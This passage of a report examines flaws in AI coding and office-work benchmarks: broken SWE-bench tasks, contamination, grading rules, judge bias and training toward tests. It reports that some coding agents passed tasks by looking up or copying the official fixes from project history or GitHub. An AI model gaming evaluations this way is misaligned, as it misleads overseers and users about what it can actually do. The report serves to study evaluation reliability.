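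OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the tasks or solutions in training. It didn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, so readers can't use its results to correct a score or compare the three developers. Even if a model can recall a fix when questioned, it may not have relied on that memory during the test.

*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) is similarly cautious, finding that SWE-bench Verified is broadly susceptible to contamination but that confirmed incidents are fewer. It also discusses Liang and colleagues' finding that models identify the right file to edit more often on this benchmark than on other software problems. Memorization could explain this, but so could the clearer issues that OpenAI's developers selected.

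### The move to SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in September 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) describe in *SWE-Bench Pro* how they tried to avoid the older benchmark's faults. People wrote a list of requirements for each task and, where necessary, gave the function names used by the tests. The tasks are also larger, with the average solution changing 107 lines across four files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need changes to only one or two lines.

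To reduce contamination, Scale chose open-source projects whose licences might deter companies from training on the code, and bought private code from startups. The benchmark has 731 public tasks, 858 held-out tasks and 276 tasks from the startups. GPT-5 at high effort solved 41.8% of the public tasks but 15.7% of the startups' tasks. Contamination may account for some of that gap, but the startups' code may have been harder to work with.

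In *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*, Sawers (2026) quotes Bing Liu, Scale AI's head of research, as saying that the limitations OpenAI had described were "core motivations" for building the new test. OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to promote the test, because it had ended its contracts with Scale AI after Meta invested in Scale.

Top scores on the public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher figure matches Claude Fable 5's score in The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Better models probably explain only part of the rise. Different test settings may also have contributed, since Deng and colleagues report 41.8% for GPT-5 as it stood in September 2025.

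In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two separate ways. In the first, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken.

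Those counts are 27.4% and 34.1% of the public tasks, so OpenAI's estimate that about 30% are broken applies to the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% from its first audit. Many of the faults were familiar, despite Scale's written requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions ask for one space where the hidden test expects two. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and did not name a replacement.

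### How a model can pass a broken task

If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% looks too high. A model with that score passed 587 of the 731 tasks and failed 144. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, the model would still have passed 56 of the 200 broken tasks in the lower count (200 − 144), or 105 of the 249 in the higher one (249 − 144). The true numbers are probably larger, since these minimums assume the model solved every sound task.

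Lenient tests explain some of these passes, because an incomplete solution can pass them. OpenAI's agent-assisted review found such tests in 4.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 tasks, and the engineers found them in 9.4%, or about 69. But even a model that passed all of those tasks must also have passed at least 26 other broken tasks by the lower count, or 36 by the higher. The faults in these other tasks should make a correct solution more likely to fail.

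A model can pass such tasks by guessing what the tests require, perhaps from the way the rest of the project is written. It might also remember the original fix, which contains whatever the hidden tests require, or find that fix while working on the task. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied official solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

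### What other auditors found

Datacurve, the startup that built the rival benchmark DeepSWE, had reported serious problems two months before OpenAI did. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* describes the audit. Datacurve drew 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and used a model to judge whether the patches worked. The benchmark's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. Datacurve put DeepSWE's error rates at 0.3% and 1.1%.

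Datacurve had a commercial interest in that comparison, and its figures depend on the judge being right. But it published its tasks, transcripts and harness, so others can check its work. It also found a flaw that affected developers unequally. The test environment contained each project's full history, including the official fix. In the attempts Datacurve reviewed, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looked up the answer more than 12% of the time, and these lookups accounted for about 25% and 18% of their passes, respectively. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never looked it up. The percentages are rough because Datacurve reviewed only about 90 attempts per model, but the difference between the Claude and GPT models is clear.

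Kim, who ran another outside audit, released evidence about individual tasks. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, used that evidence to exclude 112 of the 731 tasks. For 83 of those, Kim had mechanical evidence that the task was badly specified.

Scale AI then repaired the benchmark with Reflection AI. Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers spend 404 hours reviewing tasks that automated audits had flagged. If the engineers rewrote a task's instructions, the team accepted the change only after someone who had never seen the task solved it from the new text. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89, which together make up 66% of the benchmark.

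That 66% isn't comparable to OpenAI's 30% because it includes 247 tasks where the main change was to the grading software or test environment, often to prevent problems such as crashes and timeouts, and 21 with miscellaneous changes. The other 212 tasks had faulty instructions or tests. They make up 29% of the benchmark, very close to OpenAI's estimate.

| Audit | How the auditors judged tasks | Faulty public tasks |
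|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agent-assisted review | AI agents investigated, then a researcher decided | 200 (27.4%) |
| OpenAI, engineers' review | Five engineers per flagged task | 249 (34.1%) |
| Kim, as used in *One to More, More to One* | Released evidence for each task | 112 (15.3%) |
| Dan and colleagues | Automated audits and engineers' reviews | 212 with faulty instructions or tests (29.0%) |

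Kim's figure is lower partly because the paper excluded only tasks with published evidence against them. The other figures are fairly close to each other, even though Scale AI had a strong incentive to find fewer faults in its own benchmark than OpenAI did.

The repaired version is now almost too easy to be useful for ranking the best models. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks. Dan and colleagues also offer a harder set, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but it has only 51 tasks.

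### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Even a test with no faults checks only whether code works. Maintainers, the people who look after a software project, also want code that is readable, follows the project's style and won't cause trouble later. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how much difference this makes in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five models, without telling them who or what had written each patch.

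The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted at the time. They approved only 68%, so some of their rejections must reflect personal taste or changing standards. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%. For example, a model with a 34% approval rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were 24 points lower on average than scores based on the tests. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some had only stylistic problems, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the original bug. METR also found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality, which the tests don't measure.

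The models may still be capable of writing acceptable code, since each had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a patch after a maintainer objects. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so later models may do better. But the study does show that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean a model can finish 60% of a project's issues without help.

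The maintainers in METR's study looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's first audit, but with so few issues, the true rate could be as high as about 19%. OpenAI also counted tests as flawed whether or not they had rejected a valid patch. For example, a test that requires a particular function name is flawed even if every patch that failed it was wrong for other reasons.

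### Who benefited from the audits

OpenAI corrected its own benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and then exposed the faults in Scale AI's, but only after companies had used both to advertise their models. SWE-bench Verified had been in use for 18 months when OpenAI corrected it. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI and Anthropic were already adding footnotes about memorisation to their SWE-bench scores in spring 2026, but kept publishing the scores.

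The timing of both audits suited OpenAI. According to METR, Anthropic's models had led SWE-bench Verified for most of its history. The second audit came a month after Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, well ahead of GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in mid-June, and The Decoder reports that the change raised GPT-5.5's overall score from 65 to 76. That put it above Opus 4.8 and one point behind Fable 5.

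But readers don't have to trust OpenAI to accept its conclusions. Datacurve and Artificial Analysis had criticised SWE-bench Pro first, and Scale AI's repairs later confirmed that a large share of the tasks were faulty. The repairs didn't put OpenAI in the lead either, since GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9% on the repaired benchmark while Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 both scored above 99%. OpenAI had also published evidence of contamination in its own model alongside the evidence against its competitors.

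The first audit's choice of tasks could have favoured OpenAI if the company had used the results to correct the scores. Because o3 had trouble with all 82 flawed tasks, deleting them would have helped it more than a rival that had solved some of them. OpenAI retired the benchmark instead, so no ranking changed in this way. But outsiders can't examine the selection in detail because, as Ganhotra notes, OpenAI released no task-by-task labels for either audit. It had released them for the original 1,699 tasks in 2024.

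OpenAI had more to gain from the tests that replaced the public ones. Ganhotra reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 launch in April 2026 included a score of 73.1% on Expert-SWE, a new internal benchmark, with no results for other companies' models and no account of how OpenAI had built or checked it. When OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, it had also cited another of its own benchmarks, GDPval, as an example of better practice. In GDPval, experts write office tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the results.

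## Testing agents on office work

Office work is harder to grade than code, because nobody can test a slide deck by running it. Each builder of an office benchmark has to decide what counts as success, and their criteria differ a great deal. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for Epoch AI, compared three such tests. The best score was 74% on OpenAI's GDPval, 30% on Mercor's APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index.

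### How GDPval works

GDPval compares a model's work with a professional's. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each sector (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). The 44 chosen occupations include lawyers, nurses and audio technicians.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in total. OpenAI published 220 of them. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished work. In one, an audio technician for a touring band has to draw a one-page stage plot showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

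OpenAI had experts in each task's occupation grade work on the 220 public tasks. The experts saw the request and the files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt.

The grading was not perfectly blind, because some outputs contained clues to which model wrote them. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

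In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 beat or tied with the professional 47.6% of the time. With 220 tasks, the margin of error is at most about seven points, so the true figure could be slightly over half.

Scores also depend on how ties are counted. According to Brand and Burnham, by February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties) and GPT-5.2 at its highest effort had reached 71% (50% wins and 21% ties). The gap between the models is three points if ties count as successes and ten points if they don't.

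### Plain text and formatted files

GPT-5 did best on tasks that needed only plain text, while Claude Opus 4.1 did best on every other type of file, including PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. The experts tended to praise GPT-5 for following instructions and calculating correctly, and Claude for layout. GPT-5 lost most often because of bad formatting.

Some of GPT-5's formatting problems were easy to fix. At first, black squares appeared in more than half of its PDFs. OpenAI then wrote a longer prompt telling the model to convert each page to an image and look at it. The squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five points.

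Differences in how the models were run may also explain part of Claude's lead. OpenAI ran Claude through Anthropic's consumer app, to give it the app's new tool for creating files, and ran its own models with web search and a code interpreter. Comparisons between file types are also less reliable because the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations than the others. Even so, a company that needs accurate emails and one that needs polished slides could reasonably have used these results to choose different models.

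### What a win rate is worth at work

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a model would save. In their simplest realistic case, a professional tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. If *M* is the model's working time, *R* the review time, *H* the time the task takes by hand and *w* the model's win rate, the expected time is

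$$T = M + R + (1-w)H$$

On the public tasks, professionals averaged 404 minutes to do the work themselves (*H*) and 109 minutes to review the model's work (*R*). GPT-5 took four or five minutes, about 90 times faster than a professional, and had a win rate of 39.0%. Including the time a professional takes to review its work and redo the failures, the expected time is about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times faster than working without the model.

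By the same formula, trying a model saves time only if its win rate is above about 28%. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, so trying it would have slowed the professional down.

The estimate is too harsh in one way, because a professional could often repair a weak draft instead of starting again. When OpenAI asked other experts about the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but not as good as the professional's. But the estimate is also too generous, because it leaves out the harm from serious mistakes. The experts called about 3% of the losing work catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. One such mistake could far outweigh the hours saved on the other tasks.

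### Replacing the experts with a model

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so OpenAI trained a model to do it. The automated grader agreed with human experts on 66% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 71%.

The five-point difference between the grader and the experts is more significant when both figures are compared with chance. If guessing would give about 50% agreement, the experts did 21 points better than guessing and the grader did 16 points better, or about three-quarters as much. OpenAI itself doesn't treat the grader as a full substitute for experts.

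The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, which also suggests that many of the comparisons were close or depended on taste. Graders agree more on narrower questions, as they did on MultiChallenge. In *AgentIF-OneDay* (2026), a test of everyday tasks with attached files, a Gemini 3 Pro judge agreed with people on about 80% of individual rubric points.

### How GDPval-AA changed the test

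Artificial Analysis reuses GDPval's 220 public tasks in GDPval-AA, but runs and grades them differently. Every model works in the firm's own harness, Stirrup, which provides web search, a code sandbox and an image viewer. Model judges compare the work of two models at a time, and the firm converts the results into Elo ratings.

In the first version, Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge and was not given the professionals' work. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it with a rotating panel of judges from leading developers. It also raised the limit on an agent's turns from 100 to 250 and reset the scale so that human performance equalled 1000.

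The current version, 2.1, draws its judges from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It picks one of them for each comparison, and always picks Gemini if the task involves audio or video. Using three judges limits the effect of any one judge's favouritism, but not of a bias that all three share.

The panel doesn't seem to favour OpenAI, although OpenAI wrote the tasks and supplies one of the judges. In November 2026, none of the top 15 entries in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* was an OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 led with a rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The three are effectively tied, because each rating has a margin of error of 25 to 27 points.

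### Why the ratings aren't win rates against professionals

A GDPval-AA rating depends on where Artificial Analysis sets the scale. On a copy of the *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* from early June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had a rating of 1890 and GPT-5.5 had 1769. After the switch to version 2 later that month, their ratings had fallen to 1638 and 1531, although neither model had changed. On the standard Elo formula, Claude's expected win rate against GPT-5.5 fell only from 67% to 65%.

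Version 2 included a human baseline, but the comparison is implausible if taken literally. Claude Fable 5's rating of 1818 would mean that it beat the professionals' work about 99% of the time. Four months earlier, the highest score any model got from OpenAI's human graders was 74%, including ties. Fable 5 is a newer and stronger model, which may explain some of the gap, but judges that favor writing by models would also widen it.

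Extrapolation may add to the problem. In the current version, Artificial Analysis mostly pairs models with similar ratings, so a chain of comparisons between other models connects the leaders to anything rated far below them. Small errors can accumulate along that chain. Version 2.1 replaces the human baseline with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, fixed at 1600, so ratings now measure how models compare with each other.

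Three OpenAI models have both a published win rate from OpenAI's experts and a rating on the June copy of the first GDPval-AA leaderboard.

| Model | Win rate against professionals (OpenAI) | GDPval-AA rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1294 (high effort) |
| o3 | 35.2% | 753 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1008 (high effort) |

OpenAI's experts and the GDPval-AA ratings both put GPT-5 ahead of o3 and o4-mini, but only the experts put o3 ahead of o4-mini. The gaps between the models differ even more. The experts put o3 just behind GPT-5, whereas the ratings imply that o3 would lose to GPT-5 about 96% of the time and to o4-mini about 81% of the time.

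Different effort settings could explain some of this, since the leaderboard lists o4-mini at high effort and gives no setting for o3. The harness could also matter, because Stirrup requires an agent to submit its files with a particular tool, and a model that often fails to do so will lose however good its work is. The leaderboard also rates GPT-5 higher at low effort (1149) than at medium effort (1000), while OpenAI found that more effort improved GPT-5's results. The two tests use the same 220 tasks, but results from one can't be substituted for results from the other.

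Some tasks have also changed since they were written. More than half of the tasks involve research, and Brand and Burnham found that two public tasks relied on web pages that no longer loaded. About 5% of the tasks assume a date that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier to write now that the period is over.

### How other companies decide success

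Many office tests check whether the agent left a company's records in the right state, rather than comparing documents. Sierra's τ-bench does this for airline bookings and other customer-service work. EnterpriseOps-Gym, from the business software company ServiceNow, covers eight kinds of business operation. Artificial Analysis runs 1,117 of the EnterpriseOps-Gym tasks, and the agent passes a task only if database queries at the end find the correct records.

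AutomationBench comes from Zapier, which sells software for connecting business apps. Agents work in simulated versions of products such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Artificial Analysis, which runs 657 private tasks from the test, sorts Zapier's checks into objectives and guardrails. An objective is a change the agent must make, such as adding a customer to a spreadsheet. A guardrail is a condition that is true at the start and must stay true, such as no email having gone to the wrong client. An agent that breaks any guardrail scores zero on the task. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it completed.

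Data suppliers more often use rubrics. Mercor hired investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers to write the tasks in *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026). In one task, the agent must determine whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. It has to find the answer in a file system that also contains another client's documents and irrelevant privacy laws. A model judge then checks the answer against the rubric, and in Artificial Analysis's version the agent must meet every criterion to pass.

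Surge AI's DAYJOB series covers law, tax, healthcare and finance. The tax test has 50 assignments with 1,789 files, and agents have to notice problems that the client may have missed. Surge AI counts an attempt as a pass if it earns at least 95% of the rubric. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of attempts. This threshold is a little more forgiving than requiring every criterion, since an agent could miss two of 40 equally weighted criteria and still pass.

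HANDBOOK.md, also from Surge, tests whether agents in five business areas obey a company handbook of about 100 pages while using internal tools. Surge has also studied agents on 150 tasks in a simulated online shop. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) uses the results to rank the skills an agent needs, from using tools and planning up to adapting, staying grounded in the facts and applying common sense. A single pass rate doesn't show which of these skills an agent lacks. An agent that can't operate the order system and one that issues a foolish refund both fail the task, but a buyer would fix the two problems in different ways.

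### Where success checks go wrong

A test that checks only the final state of a database can reward an agent for doing nothing. If a customer asks to cancel a ticket and the airline's policy forbids it, the correct outcome is an unchanged booking. An agent that explains the policy passes, but so does one that crashes before reading the message, unless the test also checks what the agent told the customer. An agent that does nothing will score higher on a benchmark with more tasks where the right action is to refuse.

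Artificial Analysis separates objectives from guardrails when scoring AutomationBench, and an agent that completes no objectives scores zero. If every check counted equally, an idle agent would get credit for all the guardrails, since they are true from the start. But the scoring rule still gives credit for partial work. An agent that marks an invoice as paid without sending the payment might complete half of the objectives and leave the company worse off than before.

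Answer keys can also be wrong, as they are in some of τ-bench's airline tasks. Princeton HAL's clean version leaves out the 24 tasks with known problems, but with only 26 tasks left, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 19 points.

Sierra has kept repairing the later tests in the series. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a new version of τ³-Banking, in which agents handle customer support for a financial company. The new version has updated tasks and a grader that no longer misjudges some attempts in which the agent ran into trouble and then recovered. The update and changes to the judges on three other tests together moved most models by less than a point on Artificial Analysis's overall index. But τ³-Banking made up only 14% of the index in June, so a one-point change in the index could come from a change of about seven points on the banking test.

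Simulated customers are another source of error. In τ-bench, a model plays the customer, and the agent may fail because that model gives the wrong booking number or accepts an offer it was instructed to refuse. If these mistakes are random, they lower every agent's score and add noise. If they happen more often when an agent asks many questions, they also penalise the most careful agents.

Rubrics cover only what their writers thought of, so an answer can meet every criterion and still contain an invented fact. Artificial Analysis added a separate check against the source documents to its version of a legal benchmark from the AI company Harvey, after lawyers in Harvey's studies named invented facts as a main reason for preferring one piece of work over another. Any task with a serious invention in the answer now scores zero, however well the answer did on the rubric.

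### Tasks without a workplace

Most of these tests also leave out much of what makes office work difficult. GDPval's prompts supply everything the model needs, and the model can't ask a question or show anyone a draft. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on proprietary software, private personal data or conversations with colleagues.

OpenAI measured part of the effect of detailed prompts by cutting them to 42% of their original length. The short versions left out details such as where to find data in the files and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. But the full prompts may not be unusually detailed. The graders rated 89% of the tasks as well specified by the standards of real work, and about 3% as overspecified.

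Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) introduced a test with much more context. It has 91 private tasks in four projects, each lasting several simulated weeks. The files include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict each other. One task can involve hundreds of files. Experts from companies such as Google and McKinsey wrote the tasks.

Claude Fable 5 had the best rubric results at launch, but it met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria. Searching through files was part of the difficulty. The stronger models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the prompt and about 40% of those that needed five or more files.

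AA-Briefcase is still easier than a real project in one respect. The agent does each task separately, and later tasks may come with a standard version of the earlier work, so an agent that builds a faulty financial model in week one may not have to use it in a board presentation in week four.

The main published score is an Elo rating that combines the rubric results with comparisons of analysis and presentation, so it hides the low pass rate. In December 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* with 1811, on a scale where GPT-5.5 at medium effort is fixed at 1000. The rating shows a large improvement over GPT-5.5, but not how often Sonnet 5.5 gets a whole task right.

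### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests agents on real jobs that freelancers had completed on the hiring site Upwork. Its 240 projects took the freelancers an average of 29 hours and cost the clients about $600 each. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. Most projects involve design, video, audio or 3D models, because the evaluators must be able to see or hear the result.

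Tech Brew's *AI agents still majorly struggle with real-world work* (2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark launched. By February 2026, the top score was only 4%, from Claude Opus 4.6.

The early scores probably understated what the models could do. Agents had one hour for projects that took people days, and they lacked much of the relevant software. Programs such as Photoshop don't run on the Linux desktop that some agents used. In another setup, models had to make videos with a Google video generator that often garbled text. The organisers later extended the time limit and installed more software, but a Claude model tested with those improvements still scored only 4%.

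### Why the scores are so far apart

The table gives the best published score on each test as of the date shown. Models have improved quickly since February, so the older scores are more useful for understanding the tests than for judging current models.

| Test | Average time for a person | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | Experts find the work at least as good as a professional's | 74% (February 2026) |
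| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | A model judge checks the answer against a rubric | 30% (February 2026) |
| DAYJOB: Tax | Not given | The work earns at least 95% of the rubric | 10.8% (late 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | Evaluators find the work at least as good as a freelancer's | 4% (February 2026) |
| AA-Briefcase | Not given | The work meets every criterion | 3% (June 2026) |

Task length explains only part of the pattern. Within GDPval, models did best on tasks under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But the top score on APEX-Agents is much lower than on GDPval, even though its tasks are much shorter.

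GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have almost the same rule for success, so the 70-point gap between their scores must come mainly from differences in the tasks and tools. Writing a report about an insurance claim suits a language model far better than animating a pair of earbuds in 3D, which was one of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

On the rubric tests, a model passes a task only if it meets every criterion, which lowers the scores. In GDPval, a model can make a mistake and still win if the professional's work is worse, but a strict rubric doesn't allow for human error in this way. Harvey's legal rubrics have a median of 55 criteria, and a careful lawyer who met each one 98% of the time would meet all 55 in only about a third of cases, assuming independent mistakes. A model's score of 10% or 30% on a strict rubric is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how professionals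 would score.

Mercor used models to help make the APEX-Agents tasks harder, whereas OpenAI tried to choose tasks that represented each occupation broadly. Brand and Burnham suspect that Mercor's harness also lowers scores, because many of its 79 tools are unfamiliar wrappers around Python software that models already know how to use.

None of these tests measures how much of a job a model could take over. Brand and Burnham expect that as scores rise on the three they reviewed, models will become more useful assistants and people will spend more of their time delegating and checking. A 74% score on GDPval is compatible with that view, because its tasks don't include finding out what a client wants.

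### Public and private tasks

GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase allow a closer comparison, because Artificial Analysis runs both in the same harness and uses the same three judges to compare models' work. As of late 2026, twelve model configurations are in the top 15 of both leaderboards. The rank correlation between the two leaderboards for these twelve is about 0.5, though including only top models tends to lower the correlation.

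GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase differ most on Kimi K3.1 Pro. It is ten points behind the leader on GDPval-AA, well within the margin of error, but 139 points behind on AA-Briefcase, which implies that it would lose to the leader about 69% of the time. Muse Wonder Full shows a similar but smaller drop.

AA-Briefcase involves many more files and counts rubric results, so these models may be weaker at that kind of work. But GDPval's 220 tasks have been public since 2025, while AA-Briefcase's 91 are private, so a developer could have practised only on GDPval's. Artificial Analysis has shifted its overall index towards private tests. GDPval-AA had the largest weight in June, at 20%, but Artificial Analysis had cut it to 10% by September and has since removed it.

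## Training models toward the test

Training a model on GDPval's public tasks could make it better at office work or only better at GDPval. The second outcome would be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Benchmark scores are especially exposed to this problem because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, receives a score called a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Surge AI writes that "the reward is the only thing the model is actually optimizing." If the reward resembles a benchmark's grading, training will usually raise the model's score on that benchmark, whether or not the model becomes more useful.

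### How test material reaches a model

Companies sometimes train models on test material by accident, as when a web crawl picks up a benchmark task and its answer. The model's score then rises without any gain in skill. This may have happened with SWE-bench, where OpenAI found that models had memorised solutions.

A developer can also write thousands of its own refund complaints, with rubrics like the benchmark's, and train the model on them. The model should then get better at refund complaints, which is a good reason for its score to rise. But it may also learn habits that raise its score only under that kind of rubric, such as putting a return deadline in every letter.

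Training data matches a test more closely when it comes from the company that built the test, because the same people may have written both. Surge AI's *Research*, a page of abstracts, gives an idea of the effect. Surge trained Kimi K2.7, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on 1,465 tasks from GDP.pdf. The model's pass rate on a separate set of public GDP.pdf tasks rose from 11.0% to 24.5%. On GDPval, the share of tasks on which it earned at least 90% of the rubric points also rose, from 19.5% to 32.7%.

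Buying such data can move a developer up the seller's leaderboard, though it isn't cheating. The ComplexConstraints results from Mehta and colleagues list each model's score but not whether its developer had bought similar training data.

Of the ways to train toward a test, training on the test itself can raise the score the most while improving the model the least. A model that memorised all 75 complaints would score 100% but might be no better at handling a new one. A developer can get a milder version of this effect without training the model, by adjusting the harness until the score improves. Cline, a coding-agent company, had GPT-5.6 Sol spend 17 hours improving how its software ran the model Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. This took one billion tokens, 600 million of which went to repeated runs of the benchmark. Cline reported a final score of 88.8%, higher than Fable 5's, at less than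 a tenth of the cost.

Some of the improvements may help on other work, but a score from the same tasks can't show how many. Suppose a company tries 20 system prompts, each with a true success rate of 40%, on the complaints benchmark. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, chance alone would put the best score about seven points above the average, and the company would publish that score.

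### Surge's 1,000 training examples

Alongside ComplexConstraints, Surge built a training set of 1,000 new prompts, written through the same process as the benchmark's 75. It used about 900 of them to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. GPT-5-mini judged each answer against the prompt's rubric, and the reward was the share of criteria the answer met.

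| Test | Builder | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out companion tasks (share of criteria met) | Surge AI | 57.9% | 73.4% | +15.5 |
| AdvancedIF (all-criteria pass rate) | Meta, with Surge AI | 28.15% | 36.60% | +8.45 |
| MultiChallenge (share of conversations passed) | Scale AI | 41.1% | 51.2% | +10.1 |

On the held-out tasks, the small model scored 73.4%, almost matching the 73.9% scored by a Qwen model about 60 times its size that had not had this training. These scores are percentages of individual criteria met. The training prompts have a median of 19 criteria each, and a model with a 73.4% chance of meeting each one independently would meet all 19 in only about 0.3% of its answers. The true figure is probably higher, because failures tend to cluster, but the small model was still far from completing most of these tasks.

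Surge AI gives more weight to the other two tests because the held-out tasks have the same authors, templates and judge as the training data. AdvancedIF isn't fully separate either, since Surge's experts also wrote its prompts and rubrics.

MultiChallenge is much better evidence. Surge's competitor Scale AI built it, and its judge answers one yes-or-no question instead of applying a long rubric. The gain is also too large to be explained by the small number of conversations. Surge had trained the model only on single requests, yet the biggest improvement was in following an instruction from the start of a conversation, where the pass rate rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. In one conversation, a user asks for replies of no more than three sentences, and eight turns later asks how to set up a camera to photograph the Milky Way. The original model gave a five-sentence list in all four attempts. The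 trained model stayed within the limit every time and still covered the equipment and settings.

The improvement was uneven. Surge reports gains of 22.1, 10.5 and 5.8 points on three of the four parts of MultiChallenge. If the overall score weights all four equally, the score on the fourth part, which tests editing the right version of a document, rose by only about two points. Surge also trained the model only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between training runs.

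### Meta's training on rubrics

Meta had already tried something similar with Llama 4 Maverick. Surge's experts wrote the training prompts, and a second Maverick model, trained on thousands of expert examples, wrote the rubrics. He et al. report that the training raised Maverick's AdvancedIF score from 51.4% to 58.1%.

Surge AI's *Blog* describes this as a 13% gain from using "human-crafted rubrics as reward signals". The percentage is right as a relative increase, but the description is misleading because a model wrote the rubrics Meta used for this training.

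The evidence that Maverick improved on other tests is weak. Its MultiChallenge score rose from 37.4% to 40.3%, a gain well within the margin of error for 273 conversations. Its IFEval score barely moved, from 89.9% to 90.0%, though it had little room to rise.

Much of the AdvancedIF gain also depended on how Meta calculated the reward. Meta got its best result by rewarding the model only when an answer met every criterion, which is also how AdvancedIF scores answers. When Meta instead rewarded the share of criteria met, the score reached only 53.6%, so about two-thirds of the gain disappeared. He and colleagues suggest that all-or-nothing rewards encourage a model to satisfy the whole request, and that mistakes by the judge may make partial credit noisier. Either could be true, but matching the reward to the benchmark's scoring rule is also an easy way to raise the score. Matching isn't always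 necessary, since Surge used partial credit and still improved its smaller model on AdvancedIF.

### Surge's 1,700 coding tasks

Surge's coding experiment started from a more capable model, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code* (2026) describes as open-source and intended for long software-engineering jobs. Surge trained it on 1,700 coding tasks written by experts, and rewarded it only if its changes completed the task without breaking the software's existing behaviour. SWE-bench grades patches by a similar rule.

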